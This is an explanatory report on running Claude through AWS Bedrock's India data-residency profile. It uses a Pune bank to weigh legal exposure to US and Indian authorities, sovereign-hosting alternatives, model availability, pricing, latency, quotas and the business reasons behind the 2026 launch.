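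Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Consultancy Services chairman N. Chandrasekaran argue that India will gain more from practical uses of AI than from competing to build the largest models. Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models* contrasts their view with that of Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho. After the June order, Vembu wrote that "globalization is dead" and urged Indian organisations to try smaller models, including domestic and open-source ones.

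The companies making these arguments have commercial interests in the matter. Under a partnership with Anthropic, TCS will give Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it for regulated clients. Zoho and NxtGen compete with American suppliers. A bank's board should discount all of their claims a little, though these interests don't make any of them wrong.

The Pune bank's best reason to accept residency is that foreign disclosure is unlikely and the bank can reduce the risk further. It can choose models with zero data retention, hold its own encryption keys and require AWS to give notice of foreign demands where the law allows. It can also check its logs to see which Region handled each request. US prosecutors will never take an interest in most of its borrowers, but a weaker model might misread a salary slip every week.

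Local jurisdiction helps too. Nayara could sue Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its service two days after Nayara announced the case. The lawsuit may not have caused the reversal, since Microsoft was also talking to the EU. But a supplier with staff, data centres and large customers in India has a lot to lose by ignoring an Indian court.

Contracts and courts are much less useful against a binding US order. If Anthropic had promised an Indian bank uninterrupted access to Fable 5, it would still have had to switch the model off on 12 June, and the bank could only have claimed compensation afterwards. The case for residency is fairly strong on disclosure, but on continuity it holds only if the bank has an alternative.

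### What Indian authorities can demand

Processing in India also makes the data easier for Indian authorities to obtain. Section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 allows the central and state governments to order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information on any computer. The permitted grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of any offence. Anyone in charge of the computer must help, and can be imprisoned for up to seven years for refusing.

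A senior official, normally the home secretary of the central or a state government, approves Indian interception orders, and a committee of officials reviews them. No judge has to approve them in advance, so on this point a US criminal warrant gives the bank's customer more protection.

Police have a simpler way to obtain existing records. Under section 94 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita 2023, India's code of criminal procedure, a court or the officer in charge of a police station can order someone to produce documents, including electronic communications. From May 2027, section 36 of the DPDP Act will also let the central government call for information from organisations that handle personal data.

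The Pune bank is already subject to these powers wherever Claude runs, because it is in India and has the loan file. The India profile matters more to a multinational. If a German insurer's Bengaluru office sent European customers' claims to Claude in Hyderabad, it would bring data into India that Indian officials might otherwise have had to request from Germany. Zero data retention would help here, as it does against a US warrant, because AWS would have no stored prompt to hand over. But Section 69 also covers live interception. It is unclear how AWS would respond to an order to intercept Bedrock traffic that it says its operators can't read.

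Supporters of data sovereignty see access by Indian authorities under Indian law as part of its purpose. But a journalist or opposition politician whose records are in the system may prefer a server outside India.

### Options that go further

An institution that wants more control than the India profile gives can change who owns the building, who operates the machines or who holds the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model. The table compares the main options.

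| Option | Who operates it | Who holds the weights | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through the India profile | AWS, in its own data centres | AWS holds copies; Anthropic owns the model | AWS or Anthropic, including under a US order |
| Claude in an AWS AI Factory | AWS, in the customer's data centre | Probably AWS, on machines in the customer's building | The customer, by cutting the power; probably AWS too |
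| Downloaded model on the bank's servers | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| Downloaded model on an Indian cloud | The cloud company or the bank | Whichever of them installed it | Either of them |
| Sarvam's hosted models | Sarvam | Sarvam | Sarvam, including under an Indian order |

AWS AI Factories let customers use Claude on their own premises. Under the arrangement Amazon described on 2 December, the customer supplies space and power, and AWS installs and runs the equipment. AWS reserves each installation for one customer or a group that the customer trusts, such as a set of government agencies. Prompts and outputs stay inside the customer's security perimeter.

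The location is also easier to verify, because the bank's auditor can visit the room. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers can choose among Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, with Fable available in a limited number of regions. Akbank, a Turkish bank that must follow local data residency rules, is an early adopter.

AI Factories do less to reduce dependence. Amazon says AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set, which suggests that the customer can't copy the weights and run Claude without AWS. It is unclear whether an installation would keep working if AWS cut its connection. Even if it did, AWS would be an American company operating an American model, and an order like the one in June could require AWS to stop. A buyer should ask for both points in writing before supplying the building.

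The bank or an Indian cloud company can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer. If the developer later withdraws the model or the developer's government bans exports, the copy in Pune still works. The developer also receives no prompts, as long as the bank controls the machine's outgoing traffic.

During the June shutdown, some foreign companies made this switch. The AI startup Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026) in *Explained*. But switching to a downloadable model doesn't by itself give the bank control. If the bank called DeepSeek's own service, it would depend on a Chinese supplier instead of an American one. If it ran the downloaded model on AWS in Mumbai, AWS could still suspend the account and would still be subject to the CLOUD Act. The bank gets the full benefit only if it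 runs the model on its own servers or an Indian company's, and then it needs engineers to install updates, fix faults and check the model for misuse.

A large government AI service can already run on Indian clouds instead of American ones. BHASHINI, the state's language service, now operates entirely on Indian cloud and computing infrastructure, according to an announcement from the Indian cloud company Yotta carried by Digital India, the government's technology programme. However, translation is a narrower task than reviewing a loan file.

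Sarvam is the best-known Indian company that both trains models and sells access to them. Its chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, responded to the June order by warning users not to "confuse access with ownership". In Business Today's *Don't confuse access with ownership* (2026), he defined sovereign AI as the ability to use and improve AI systems within one's own perimeter. Kumar called Sarvam 105B India's first sovereign model built from scratch. In June, the company was preparing to offer banks and governments a service for running models.

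By Kumar's definition, a bank that rents Sarvam's hosted model still has access without ownership. Sarvam would be under Indian law, which removes most of the risk from US orders, but it could raise prices, retire a model or go out of business. To own the model in his sense, the bank would need a copy of the weights on its own machines and the right to modify them.

The Indian alternatives also need foreign hardware. Kumar said Sarvam had trained its models on about 3,400 H100 chips and brought India's first cluster of the newer Blackwell chips online. Both come from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government controls. A halt in chip sales would take effect more slowly than the loss of a hosted model, because chips already in India would keep working, but it would still make it hard for Sarvam to train larger models or serve many more customers.

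The bank could use Opus 5 through the India profile for most loan summaries and keep a downloadable model on an Indian company's servers in case AWS or Anthropic stops the service. The reserve model would have to pass tests on the bank's loan files beforehand. The bank would also need copies of its prompts and records outside AWS. Nayara found a new email provider quickly, but its old messages were still with Microsoft.

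## What do customers gain or lose in models, price and speed?

Customers who choose the India profile give up Anthropic's newest models and pay roughly 10 per cent more than they would with the global profile. In return, their data stays in India and they save at most a fraction of a second per request. The Pune bank would pay about two US cents more per loan file. It will probably care more about the missing models and about what happens when both Indian Regions are busy.

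### Which Claude models run in India

The India profiles cover the three models from the October launch: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Free Press Journal's report on the launch linked to an article about the release of Opus 5.5, so that model was already on sale. As of 1 November, AWS offered Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 from Mumbai and Hyderabad only through the global profile. Neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have announced an India profile for them since.

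There is no sign of an India profile for Fable 5.1 or its successor, Fable 5.2, so a bank whose data must stay in India should plan without them. AWS first offered Fable 5 from Virginia and Stockholm. It later gave Fable 5.1 a profile for customers in the United States and Canada, but customers calling from Frankfurt, Zurich or Milan could use only the global profile.

AWS can already restrict where the 5.5 models process requests to certain locations outside India. 송 (2026) reported in *AWS GovCloud서 클로드 코드 쓴다…오푸스·소넷 5.5로 ITAR 업무 길 열려* that on 5 October, the day the Indian service opened, AWS published a guide to using Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in GovCloud, its separate cloud for US government and regulated work.

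A new version of Claude may not have the same location options as its predecessor. The table shows the smallest area to which AWS would confine a request from each of four Asian countries at the start of November.

| Model | India | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | India | Worldwide only | Seoul | Worldwide only |
| Opus 5.5 | Worldwide only | Japan | Worldwide only | Worldwide only |
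| Sonnet 5 | India | Worldwide only | Seoul | Singapore |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Worldwide only | Worldwide only | Worldwide only | Worldwide only |

AWS hasn't explained these differences, so an Indian bank can't assume that Opus 5.5 or the next Opus model will join Opus 5 in the India profile.

AWS warns on its pages for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 that at least one of each model's inference profiles has a "limited model selection", and that it might not release new models for such profiles. AWS doesn't name the profiles, which could be India's, Australia's or both. A bank should therefore confirm with AWS whether the warning applies to the India profile before building a large system on it.

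AWS won't retire Sonnet 5 before 30 June 2027 or Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, so the bank has some time to plan. If no newer Claude model has an India profile when AWS retires them, the bank would have to send its data abroad, change supplier or pay for Claude in its own data centre. On Bedrock, the OpenAI models Terra and Luna are the obvious substitutes, because AWS already runs them in India.

How much the bank loses by staying on Opus 5 depends on the task. Opus 5 was ten weeks old when it was added to the India profile, and it may summarise a salary slip as well as its successor does. That is less likely for Haiku 4.5, which had already been on Bedrock for almost a year when it was added. The bank could test the difference by running 200 realistic but invented loan files through Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 with the global profile, then having loan officers mark the summaries without knowing which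 model wrote them. Because the files would contain no real customer data, the requests could be processed in any country.

### A month of loan files

Bedrock charges by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost more than input tokens, which make up the prompt. Output includes any reasoning the model does before it answers.

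Suppose the Pune bank processes 50,000 loan files in a month, each with 20,000 input tokens of documents (about 15,000 words) and 4,000 output tokens of reasoning and summary. It would use one billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens that month.

LLM Reference's *Using Claude Opus 5 on AWS Bedrock*, updated on 17 October, lists prices of $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens without specifying a profile. Both are exactly 10 per cent above round prices of $5 and $25, which suggests that they apply to geographic profiles such as India's. At those rates, the bank pays $5,500 for input and $5,500 for output.

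If the 10 per cent saving that AWS advertises comes off the India price, a customer who switches to the global profile saves $1,100 a month. But if AWS sets the India price by adding a 10 per cent surcharge for geographic profiles to the global price, the customer saves $1,000, or about 9.1 per cent of the $11,000 India bill.

| Profile for Opus 5 | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
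|---|---|---|---|
| India | $5.50 | $27.50 | $11,000 |
| Global, if it is 10 per cent cheaper than India | $4.95 | $24.75 | $9,900 |
| Global, if India carries a 10 per cent surcharge | $5.00 | $25.00 | $10,000 |

Either way, local processing adds 2.0 to 2.2 cents to the cost of a loan file. If the listed prices are the global ones, the India bill would be $12,100 to $12,222 and the extra cost would be slightly higher. AWS sets its price by the Region the customer calls from, so the bank should check the Mumbai price before it budgets. AWS offers the lower global price only for some models. Sonnet 5 is one of them, according to Barking Iguana's *Spreading Bedrock Load with Cross-Region Inference Profiles*.

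AWS's current Mumbai prices for the two smaller models are unclear. Anthropic launched Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At those prices the month would cost $2,000, or $2,200 with a 10 per cent surcharge. Earlier Sonnet models cost $3 and $15. If Sonnet 5 costs the same, the month would cost $6,000 with the global profile and $6,600 with the India profile.

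The choice of model therefore affects the bill far more than the choice of profile. If Haiku 4.5 can sort incoming documents well enough, the bank saves more by using it for that task in India than by sending all the work abroad to Opus 5.

The bank may also save money on work that can run overnight, such as a monthly review of existing loans, though not when a borrower is waiting at a branch. AWS lists Opus 5 as supporting batch inference, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. AWS has usually charged half the normal price for this. If it does so for Opus 5 with the India profile, the month would cost about $5,500, well below the normal global price. Batch jobs have worked with inference profiles since December 2024, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, but the bank should test one with the India profile before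 relying on it.

Missing a price cut could be the largest cost of choosing India. The headline that Free Press Journal linked to described Opus 5.5 as costing 40 per cent less, but didn't name the model it was cheaper than. If the comparison was with Opus 5's price per token, the bank's bill for the month would be about $6,000 with Opus 5.5 and the global profile. The bank would then be paying $5,000 extra to process its requests in India with an older model. But "cost" in such announcements can also mean the cost of completing a task, which depends on how many tokens a model uses.

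### How much time does a shorter route save?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. Mumbai and Hyderabad are roughly 620 kilometres apart, so a signal takes at least 6 milliseconds to make the round trip. The eastern United States is about 13,000 kilometres from Mumbai, so the round trip takes at least 130 milliseconds.

Local processing therefore saves at least 124 milliseconds on a request that would otherwise have gone to Virginia. The real saving is larger because cables don't follow the shortest path and equipment along the way adds delay. A round trip of around 200 milliseconds would be normal. But the global profile sometimes sends requests to closer regions, such as Singapore, which is about 3,900 kilometres away and has a minimum round trip of 39 milliseconds. If it sends a request to Mumbai, using the India profile instead saves no time.

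Generating the text takes much longer than the network delay. A 300-word summary is about 400 tokens, and a model that generates 50 tokens a second needs 8 seconds to produce it, plus time for processing the prompt and reasoning. Saving 124 milliseconds would shorten the wait by about 1.5 per cent. If the application displays the text as the model generates it, the network delay postpones the first word but doesn't slow the rest, and a loan officer wouldn't notice the difference in either case.

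A caller speaking to an automated telephone agent might notice a difference of 124 milliseconds. People expect an answer almost as soon as they stop talking, and the system first has to recognise the speech, get the model's first words and turn them into sound. If the bank aims to do all this in one second, 124 milliseconds is about an eighth of that time. A faster model could help just as much, so the bank should try Haiku 4.5 before crediting any improvement to the location.

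Small delays also add up when an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in steps, calls the model many times in a row. Over 200 steps, a delay of 124 milliseconds per step adds about 25 seconds. If each step otherwise takes three seconds, avoiding the delay cuts the total from 10 minutes and 25 seconds to 10 minutes, which hardly matters. If each step otherwise takes half a second, the delay makes up a fifth of the total time.

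Business Standard reported that customers at the October launch cited lower latency as a benefit, but it gave no figures. Neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have published timings for the India profile. Requests that would otherwise have gone overseas should be faster because the data travels a shorter distance, but busy machines in India could cancel out the gain.

A bank can measure this itself by sending the same invented prompts through both profiles throughout a working day and recording the time until the first token arrives. The reply doesn't show where the model ran, so the bank has to match each timing to the destination in CloudTrail. Without that step, the average for the global profile would mix requests that stayed in Mumbai with others that crossed an ocean.

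### Quotas and the Diwali rush

A quota is the most that AWS lets one customer use in a given time. Bedrock mainly counts tokens per minute, and it rejects requests over the limit with a throttling error. Capacity is the amount of work the machines can do, and it can run out even when a customer is within its quota.

According to the blog Barking Iguana, AWS sets separate Sonnet 5 token quotas for geographic and global profiles in each account and source Region. Adding destination Regions doesn't increase either quota. The blog's author writes with the help of a language model, so a bank should confirm these details in its AWS console, which also shows the bank's actual limits. Those limits depend partly on the bank's payment history and location.

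The Pune bank's example month averages about 28,000 tokens a minute around the clock. If the bank does the work in 22 eight-hour days, the average during working hours rises to about 114,000, so a quota sized to the monthly average would be too small even on a normal working day. A festival surge of three to five times the working-hours average would require 340,000 to 570,000 tokens a minute.

The bank can ask AWS for a higher quota. Barking Iguana advises asking after traffic has started, because AWS gives priority to accounts that already use their allowance. It also points out that a second source Region comes with a second quota. An Indian customer could so send some requests from Mumbai and others from Hyderabad. This raises the customer's limit but doesn't add any machines, because requests from either city go to the same two Regions.

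The global profile has more capacity. In a post for customers in Southeast Asia and Taiwan, AWS's *Global cross-Region inference for latest Anthropic Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models* lists higher quotas among its main advantages. The global profile also uses machines in places where demand peaks at other times. For example, at 11 a.m. in Mumbai, it is 12:30 a.m. in Virginia in winter. Mumbai and Hyderabad share a time zone, public holidays and tax deadlines, so demand peaks in both at the same time.

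Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two Indian Regions can handle 100 units of work and normally receive 60. If demand triples for Diwali, they receive 180 and have to turn away or delay 80. If a worldwide pool could handle 2,000 units and normally received 1,200, the same 120 extra units would raise its load to only 1,320. AWS hasn't published the real figures, and it may have installed more spare capacity in India than this example assumes.

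AWS offers reserved capacity or a faster priority service for some models, but neither is available for Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Provisioned Throughput, an older way to buy guaranteed capacity, doesn't work with inference profiles, which these models need to run in India. A bank that needs a guaranteed response time during the festival season would have to negotiate it with AWS.

When requests start to fail, an application whose data must stay in India could wait and try again, or queue less urgent files for the evening. It could also switch from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 through the India profile, since each model has its own quota. The bank should test Sonnet 5's summaries in advance, because nobody will have time to check them properly during the rush.

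Pooling two Regions doesn't help if Bedrock's Mumbai endpoint stops responding, because an application configured with only that address can't reach the machines in Hyderabad. The programmers need to include the Hyderabad address too and practise switching to it. Hyderabad might then have to serve customers from both cities, so the bank should expect slower service even if the switch works.

### Bedrock features that work in India

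The India profile supports most of the features AWS lists for the models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 accept up to a million tokens of input. Both support prompt caching, tools and compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue it. However, AWS lists these features for the bedrock-runtime endpoint, not for each profile, and a profile may not support all of them. Haiku 4.5, for example, lacks structured outputs with the India profile, so it is worth testing every feature an application depends on.

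Caching can save a bank money when it attaches, say, the same 30-page lending policy to every loan file, because Bedrock charges less to reuse stored text than to read it again. The repeated part must have at least 512 tokens for Opus 5 or 1,024 for Sonnet 5. But routing between Regions can force Bedrock to store the text again at busy times, according to Barking Iguana. The India profile has only two destinations, so it may reuse stored text more often than the global one, but no published figures confirm this.

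A bank can also label its spending by creating its own profiles, called application inference profiles, on top of the India profile in both Mumbai and Hyderabad. It might create one for loan summaries and another for customer complaints, so that finance staff can see what each costs. The charges appear on the AWS bill under Anthropic's name.

Customers need to check separately where other Bedrock services run. If the bank wants Claude to answer staff questions from thousands of internal policies, it first needs an embedding model, which turns passages into numbers so that software can find the relevant ones. Amazon's Titan Text Embeddings V2 runs entirely within either Indian Region. Amazon's Rerank model, which sorts the retrieved passages by relevance, is available only in Oregon, Canada, Frankfurt and Tokyo. Using it would send policy extracts abroad even if Claude wrote the answer in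 Hyderabad. The bank could skip reranking or run another ranking model on its own machines.

A service that AWS offers in Mumbai may still process some requests in other Regions. Guardrails, which filters prompts and replies, and Data Automation, which extracts information from documents, each have their own cross-Region routing. AWS warns that services built on Bedrock may route requests across Regions and refers customers to each service's documentation.

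On 2 December, Amazon announced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents that stay in the customer's AWS environment. It is unclear whether these agents can use the India profile.

### Choosing a profile by type of work

The bank should choose the profile based on what the prompt contains. If the prompt includes customer data, or anything a rule or contract requires to stay in India, the bank should use the India profile and accept the older model. If it contains only material the bank would be willing to publish, the global profile is cheaper and offers newer models. Price and speed matter mainly when the bank is choosing a model or deciding when to run the work.

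| Work | Profile | How to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan files and insurance claims | India | Opus 5 or Sonnet 5; batch if nobody is waiting and tests succeed |
| Brokers' client records and telecoms subscriber data | India, with global calls blocked | Queue requests or switch to another India model when busy |
| Telephone service for identified customers | India | Try Haiku 4.5 first and measure the delay |
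| Sorting large numbers of customer documents | India | Haiku 4.5, with difficult cases going to Opus 5 |
| Research on published company accounts | Global | The newest model that justifies its price |
| Programming without customer data, passwords or confidential code | Global | Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 |
| Product descriptions for a festival sale | Global | The cheapest model that writes well enough |

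A chatbot on the bank's public website also belongs on the India profile, even if it is meant only for general questions, because the programmers can't control what people type into it.

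## Why did Anthropic and Amazon offer this in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic and Amazon agreed to run more Claude inference in Asia. The agreement best explains the timing of the Indian service, although Indian customers had wanted local processing before then. Anthropic also risked losing banks and insurers to rivals, because Google was selling Indian processing for a current model by July and OpenAI followed in August. Anthropic and Amazon mostly cite demand, but their market figures are weak evidence of demand for this service.

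### What Anthropic's Indian figures measure

Anthropic's most detailed figures come from a sample of about a million conversations on Claude.ai, its website and app, between 13 and 20 November 2025. India accounted for 5.8 per cent of use, second only to the United States. This is probably what Anthropic means when it calls India the second-largest market for Claude.ai. The ranking is by use, so it doesn't show how much Indians pay. The sample also leaves out companies that call Claude through Bedrock, the only customers who can use the India profile.

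Anthropic's September 2025 index had put India's share of Claude use at 7.2 per cent and the United States' at 21.6 per cent, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. India's share was lower in November, but its use of Claude may still have grown, since a country's share falls whenever use grows faster elsewhere.

India's high rank is due in large part to its population. India ranked 101st of 116 countries in the November sample when usage was adjusted for the number of working-age people. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026) gave a rank of 98th in March, with use per person at 28 per cent of the world average.

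Software accounts for 45.2 per cent of Claude tasks in India, the highest share of any country. Anthropic calculated this by matching conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks people do in different jobs. The figure covers every task it could match, including students' programming homework, not just tasks done for work. By a separate measure, 51.3 per cent of Indian use was for work, compared with 46 per cent worldwide.

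India's large number of programmers is weak evidence of a need for servers in Mumbai, though it is a good reason to open an office in Bengaluru. Much programming involves no customer data. India is also the world's largest exporter of IT services, and an engineer in Chennai who maintains a German bank's software may need to keep the data in Europe.

The revenue figure is more relevant because it includes business customers. In February 2026, Anthropic said its run-rate revenue in India, or what it would earn there in a year at its recent pace, had doubled since October 2025. Anthropic gave no amounts, so the increase could have been $20 million or $200 million.

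The doubling also doesn't show that India was growing faster than other markets. Anthropic says its worldwide run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. The two periods only partly overlap, but if worldwide revenue more than tripled in about four months, sales could easily have doubled in many countries.

More direct evidence came with the October launch. Business Standard reported that Anthropic said Indian organisations had repeatedly asked to run inference locally, though Anthropic was promoting a product and didn't say how many had asked. Open Magazine similarly wrote that many Indian sectors couldn't use Claude effectively because it didn't process data in India. That overstates what the law requires, but a cautious bank may refuse to process data abroad even where the law allows it.

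### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sold first

Anthropic's rivals had reached the same conclusion about Indian customers, and some had acted on it much earlier. In October 2024, Google offered to store and process data for Gemini 1.5 Flash in India. Business Standard reporter Mishra wrote that demand for local processing was growing and that Google expected the offer to appeal to public bodies and financial companies. AWS and Anthropic gave much the same reasons two years later.

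Google next offered Gemini 2.5 Flash with processing in India from July 2025, but only to customers who reserved capacity in advance (*Localizing our cutting-edge AI tools for Indian innovation*, 2025). A bank can justify reserving capacity for a busy customer service system, but probably not for a trial with 200 loan files.

In July 2026, Google added Gemini 3.5 Flash and committed to processing requests to it in India, according to its *Deepening our commitment to India’s AI ambition* (2026). Google also began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run inside Indian data centres with no connection to the public internet. Amazon didn't announce its comparable option for Claude, AI Factories, until December.

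Google Cloud commits to processing requests in India for its own models but not for Claude. For other companies' models, it makes that kind of commitment only for the United States, the European Union, Belgium, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan. An Indian bank that already uses Google Cloud and wants Claude processed in India therefore has a reason to open an AWS account.

Microsoft's offer depends on the product. Microsoft promised Indian customers local processing for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, by the end of 2025. The promise applies "under normal operations", and a bank with a strict rule about where data is processed would need Microsoft to explain that phrase. Because the promise is for Copilot, it also wouldn't help a programmer who wants to build a loan app.

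Programmers use Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock. In mid-2026, Microsoft sold some models by the token with processing confined to its South India region, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, which were both well behind OpenAI's latest. On 9 July, it put GPT-5.6 on general sale and introduced an Asia-Pacific Data Zone, which keeps processing within the region but not within any one country (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has since opened another group of data centres in Hyderabad, where it says services will become available over time.

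On 18 August, AWS began processing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in India.

| Date | Offer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google's lighter line of models |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reserved capacity only |
| End of 2025 (promised) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Local "under normal operations" |
| By mid-2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini on Microsoft Foundry | Older models |
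| July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Doesn't cover Claude on Google Cloud |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on Bedrock | Excludes the flagship, Sol |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 on Bedrock | Excludes the 5.5 and Fable models |

OpenAI's models also put pressure on Claude's price. eWeek reported that OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 per cent and Terra by 20 per cent on 30 July, and that AWS passed the cuts on to Bedrock customers. Terra would now cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, based on the prices Microsoft published earlier that month. Processing the Pune bank's 50,000 loan files would then cost $4,400 a month, or $4,840 if Indian processing adds 10 per cent, compared with about $11,000 for Opus 5. Terra may need more or fewer tokens for the same work, and its summaries may be worse, but a bank would want to test it.

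### What AWS needs in India to run Claude

To process a request in Hyderabad, AWS needs a complete copy of the model there. The weights have to be in the fast memory of the chips that run the model, because the chips read a large part of them for every token they generate. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but suppose one has 500 billion weights of one byte each, or 500 gigabytes in total. Five chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each could just hold it, but AWS would need more to leave room for customers' prompts.

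Each city needs its own copy of the model because splitting one copy between Mumbai and Hyderabad would be too slow. Chips that share a model exchange partial results many times for each token, and a signal takes at least 3 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. If each token required 100 exchanges, the signals alone would take at least 0.3 seconds per token, and a 400-token summary would take at least two minutes instead of about eight seconds.

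To keep all three launch models ready in both cities, AWS needs at least six copies in memory, even at night when few Indian customers are working. Serving the first customer is therefore very expensive, but adding the next hundred costs fairly little. AWS can recover some of the cost at night because Mumbai and Hyderabad also handle global requests to Haiku 4.5. A machine that summarises loan files for customers in Pune in the afternoon can answer requests from California overnight.

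These fixed costs might also explain why suppliers leave their most capable models out of India. Such models probably need more chips per copy and have fewer customers to share the cost. This is only a plausible guess, because eWeek notes that neither AWS nor OpenAI has given a reason for leaving out Sol.

Each copy of Claude's weights also needs protection, because anyone who stole one could run the model without paying Anthropic or keeping its safeguards. A site in Hyderabad therefore has to be as secure as one in Virginia.

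The chips need a steady supply of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the building must remove. Cooling is harder in Hyderabad, where summer afternoons can exceed 40°C, than in Stockholm. For scale, a partnership between OpenAI and the Indian conglomerate Tata, also reported by eWeek, starts with 100 megawatts of computing capacity. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, that would power about 67,000 chips. Six copies of the imaginary model would use a tiny fraction of that power, but serving India's banks at peak hours would require many more copies.

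Amazon says Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, an AI chip Amazon designs. Trainium is therefore the chip most likely to run Claude in India, though Amazon's statement covers Bedrock as a whole, not the Indian Regions specifically. AWS also uses Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* reports that AWS supplies Trainium, Nvidia chips or both for the systems it installs in customers' buildings.

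Amazon plans to invest more than $21 billion in Indian cloud infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, or about $4.2 billion a year. The plan includes more data centre capacity in Mumbai and Hyderabad. AWS had recently broken ground on a new Hyderabad building when eWeek reported on the plan in September. That building can't have been ready for the October launch, so the machines now serving Claude must be in older buildings. The plan is good evidence that Amazon expects Indian demand to grow, but it covers cloud services in general, including storage and databases, and doesn't show how much of the money will go to AI or to Claude.

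### The April agreement

Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, its reseller and one of its largest investors. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, when it added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if certain commercial milestones are met. Its total investment could reach $33 billion. Neither company specified the milestones when it announced the deal, so it is unclear whether sales in India count towards them.

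In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years, securing up to 5 gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude. That is 50 times the initial capacity of OpenAI's partnership with Tata. Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt to be available by the end of 2026 and said it would use some of the extra capacity for Claude on Bedrock.

The agreement also includes what Amazon calls "a meaningful expansion of international inference in Asia and Europe". Anthropic described the commitment similarly, and neither company named a country, a date or an amount of capacity. The published terms therefore don't show that Amazon owed Anthropic an Indian service, but Anthropic promised one on Amazon's servers less than four months later.

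A shortage of capacity may explain why Anthropic hadn't offered this sooner. In April it admitted that growth had strained its infrastructure and made Claude less reliable at busy times, especially for individual users. A company in that position has a strong reason to put its chips where they can serve customers anywhere, and reserving some for India would have made the shortage worse elsewhere. The new capacity made it easier to reserve chips for India.

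The relationship also helps explain why the service is on Bedrock. AWS is Anthropic's main cloud provider, has agreed to expand in Asia, and already had the Indian Regions the service needed.

Offering a model that runs in India helps Amazon keep the rest of a customer's business. If the Pune bank stores its loan files with AWS in Mumbai but can use a good model in India only through Google, it has a reason to move the files too. When the OpenAI models arrived, Satinder Pal Singh of AWS India told Amazon that companies needed "frontier intelligence that runs where their data already lives". He was advertising the service, but he described AWS's incentive accurately. AWS benefits whether the bank chooses Claude or Terra.

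### Japan, Australia, Seoul and Singapore

India was one of several countries to get local processing for Claude. In October 2025, AWS introduced geographic profiles for Japan, covering the Tokyo and Osaka Regions, and for Australia, covering Sydney and Melbourne. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock cross-Region inference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5* recommended these profiles to banks, healthcare providers and government agencies.

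Customers in Japan and Australia got local processing for Haiku 4.5 in the month Anthropic released it. Indian customers waited almost a year for the same model, even though AWS had two Regions in India as well. Anthropic was at least considering India when it released Haiku 4.5, because The Economic Times reported that month that it was interested in Indian data centres and was in talks with AWS. India's larger share of Claude.ai conversations evidently didn't give it priority.

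South Korea and Singapore got in-country processing of current Claude models on 29 September 2026, six days before India. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 y Sonnet 5 llegan a Seúl y Singapur*, reported that AWS processed Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 entirely in Seoul, and Sonnet 5 entirely in Singapore. As it did for India, AWS mentioned finance, health and the public sector. Unlike the Indian service, the Seoul and Singapore services can't pass requests to a second Region at busy times.

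Three Asian launches within a week look like parts of one programme. The April commitment to expand inference in Asia is a better explanation for them than any reason specific to India, though the companies haven't publicly connected them.

### Which reasons explain the timing?

Regulation helps explain who wants the service but not why it arrived in 2026. The Reserve Bank's payment rule dates from 2018 and SEBI's cloud framework from 2023, while the new personal data law doesn't take full effect until May 2027. Early preparation for that law may have added to demand in 2026. But Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore have different laws, and AWS offered customers there nearly the same service.

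Competition fits the dates better, except for OpenAI's launch. Anthropic made its promise at the start of August, two weeks before OpenAI's models became available in India, so it wasn't responding to that launch. It may have known the launch was coming, since both companies work with AWS. Google's July announcement is a more likely prompt, but Anthropic had been considering Indian data centres since the previous October. Competition may have affected when Anthropic made the promise or how quickly it delivered. Companies seldom admit that a rival forced them to act, and neither Anthropic nor AWS has said that competition played a part.

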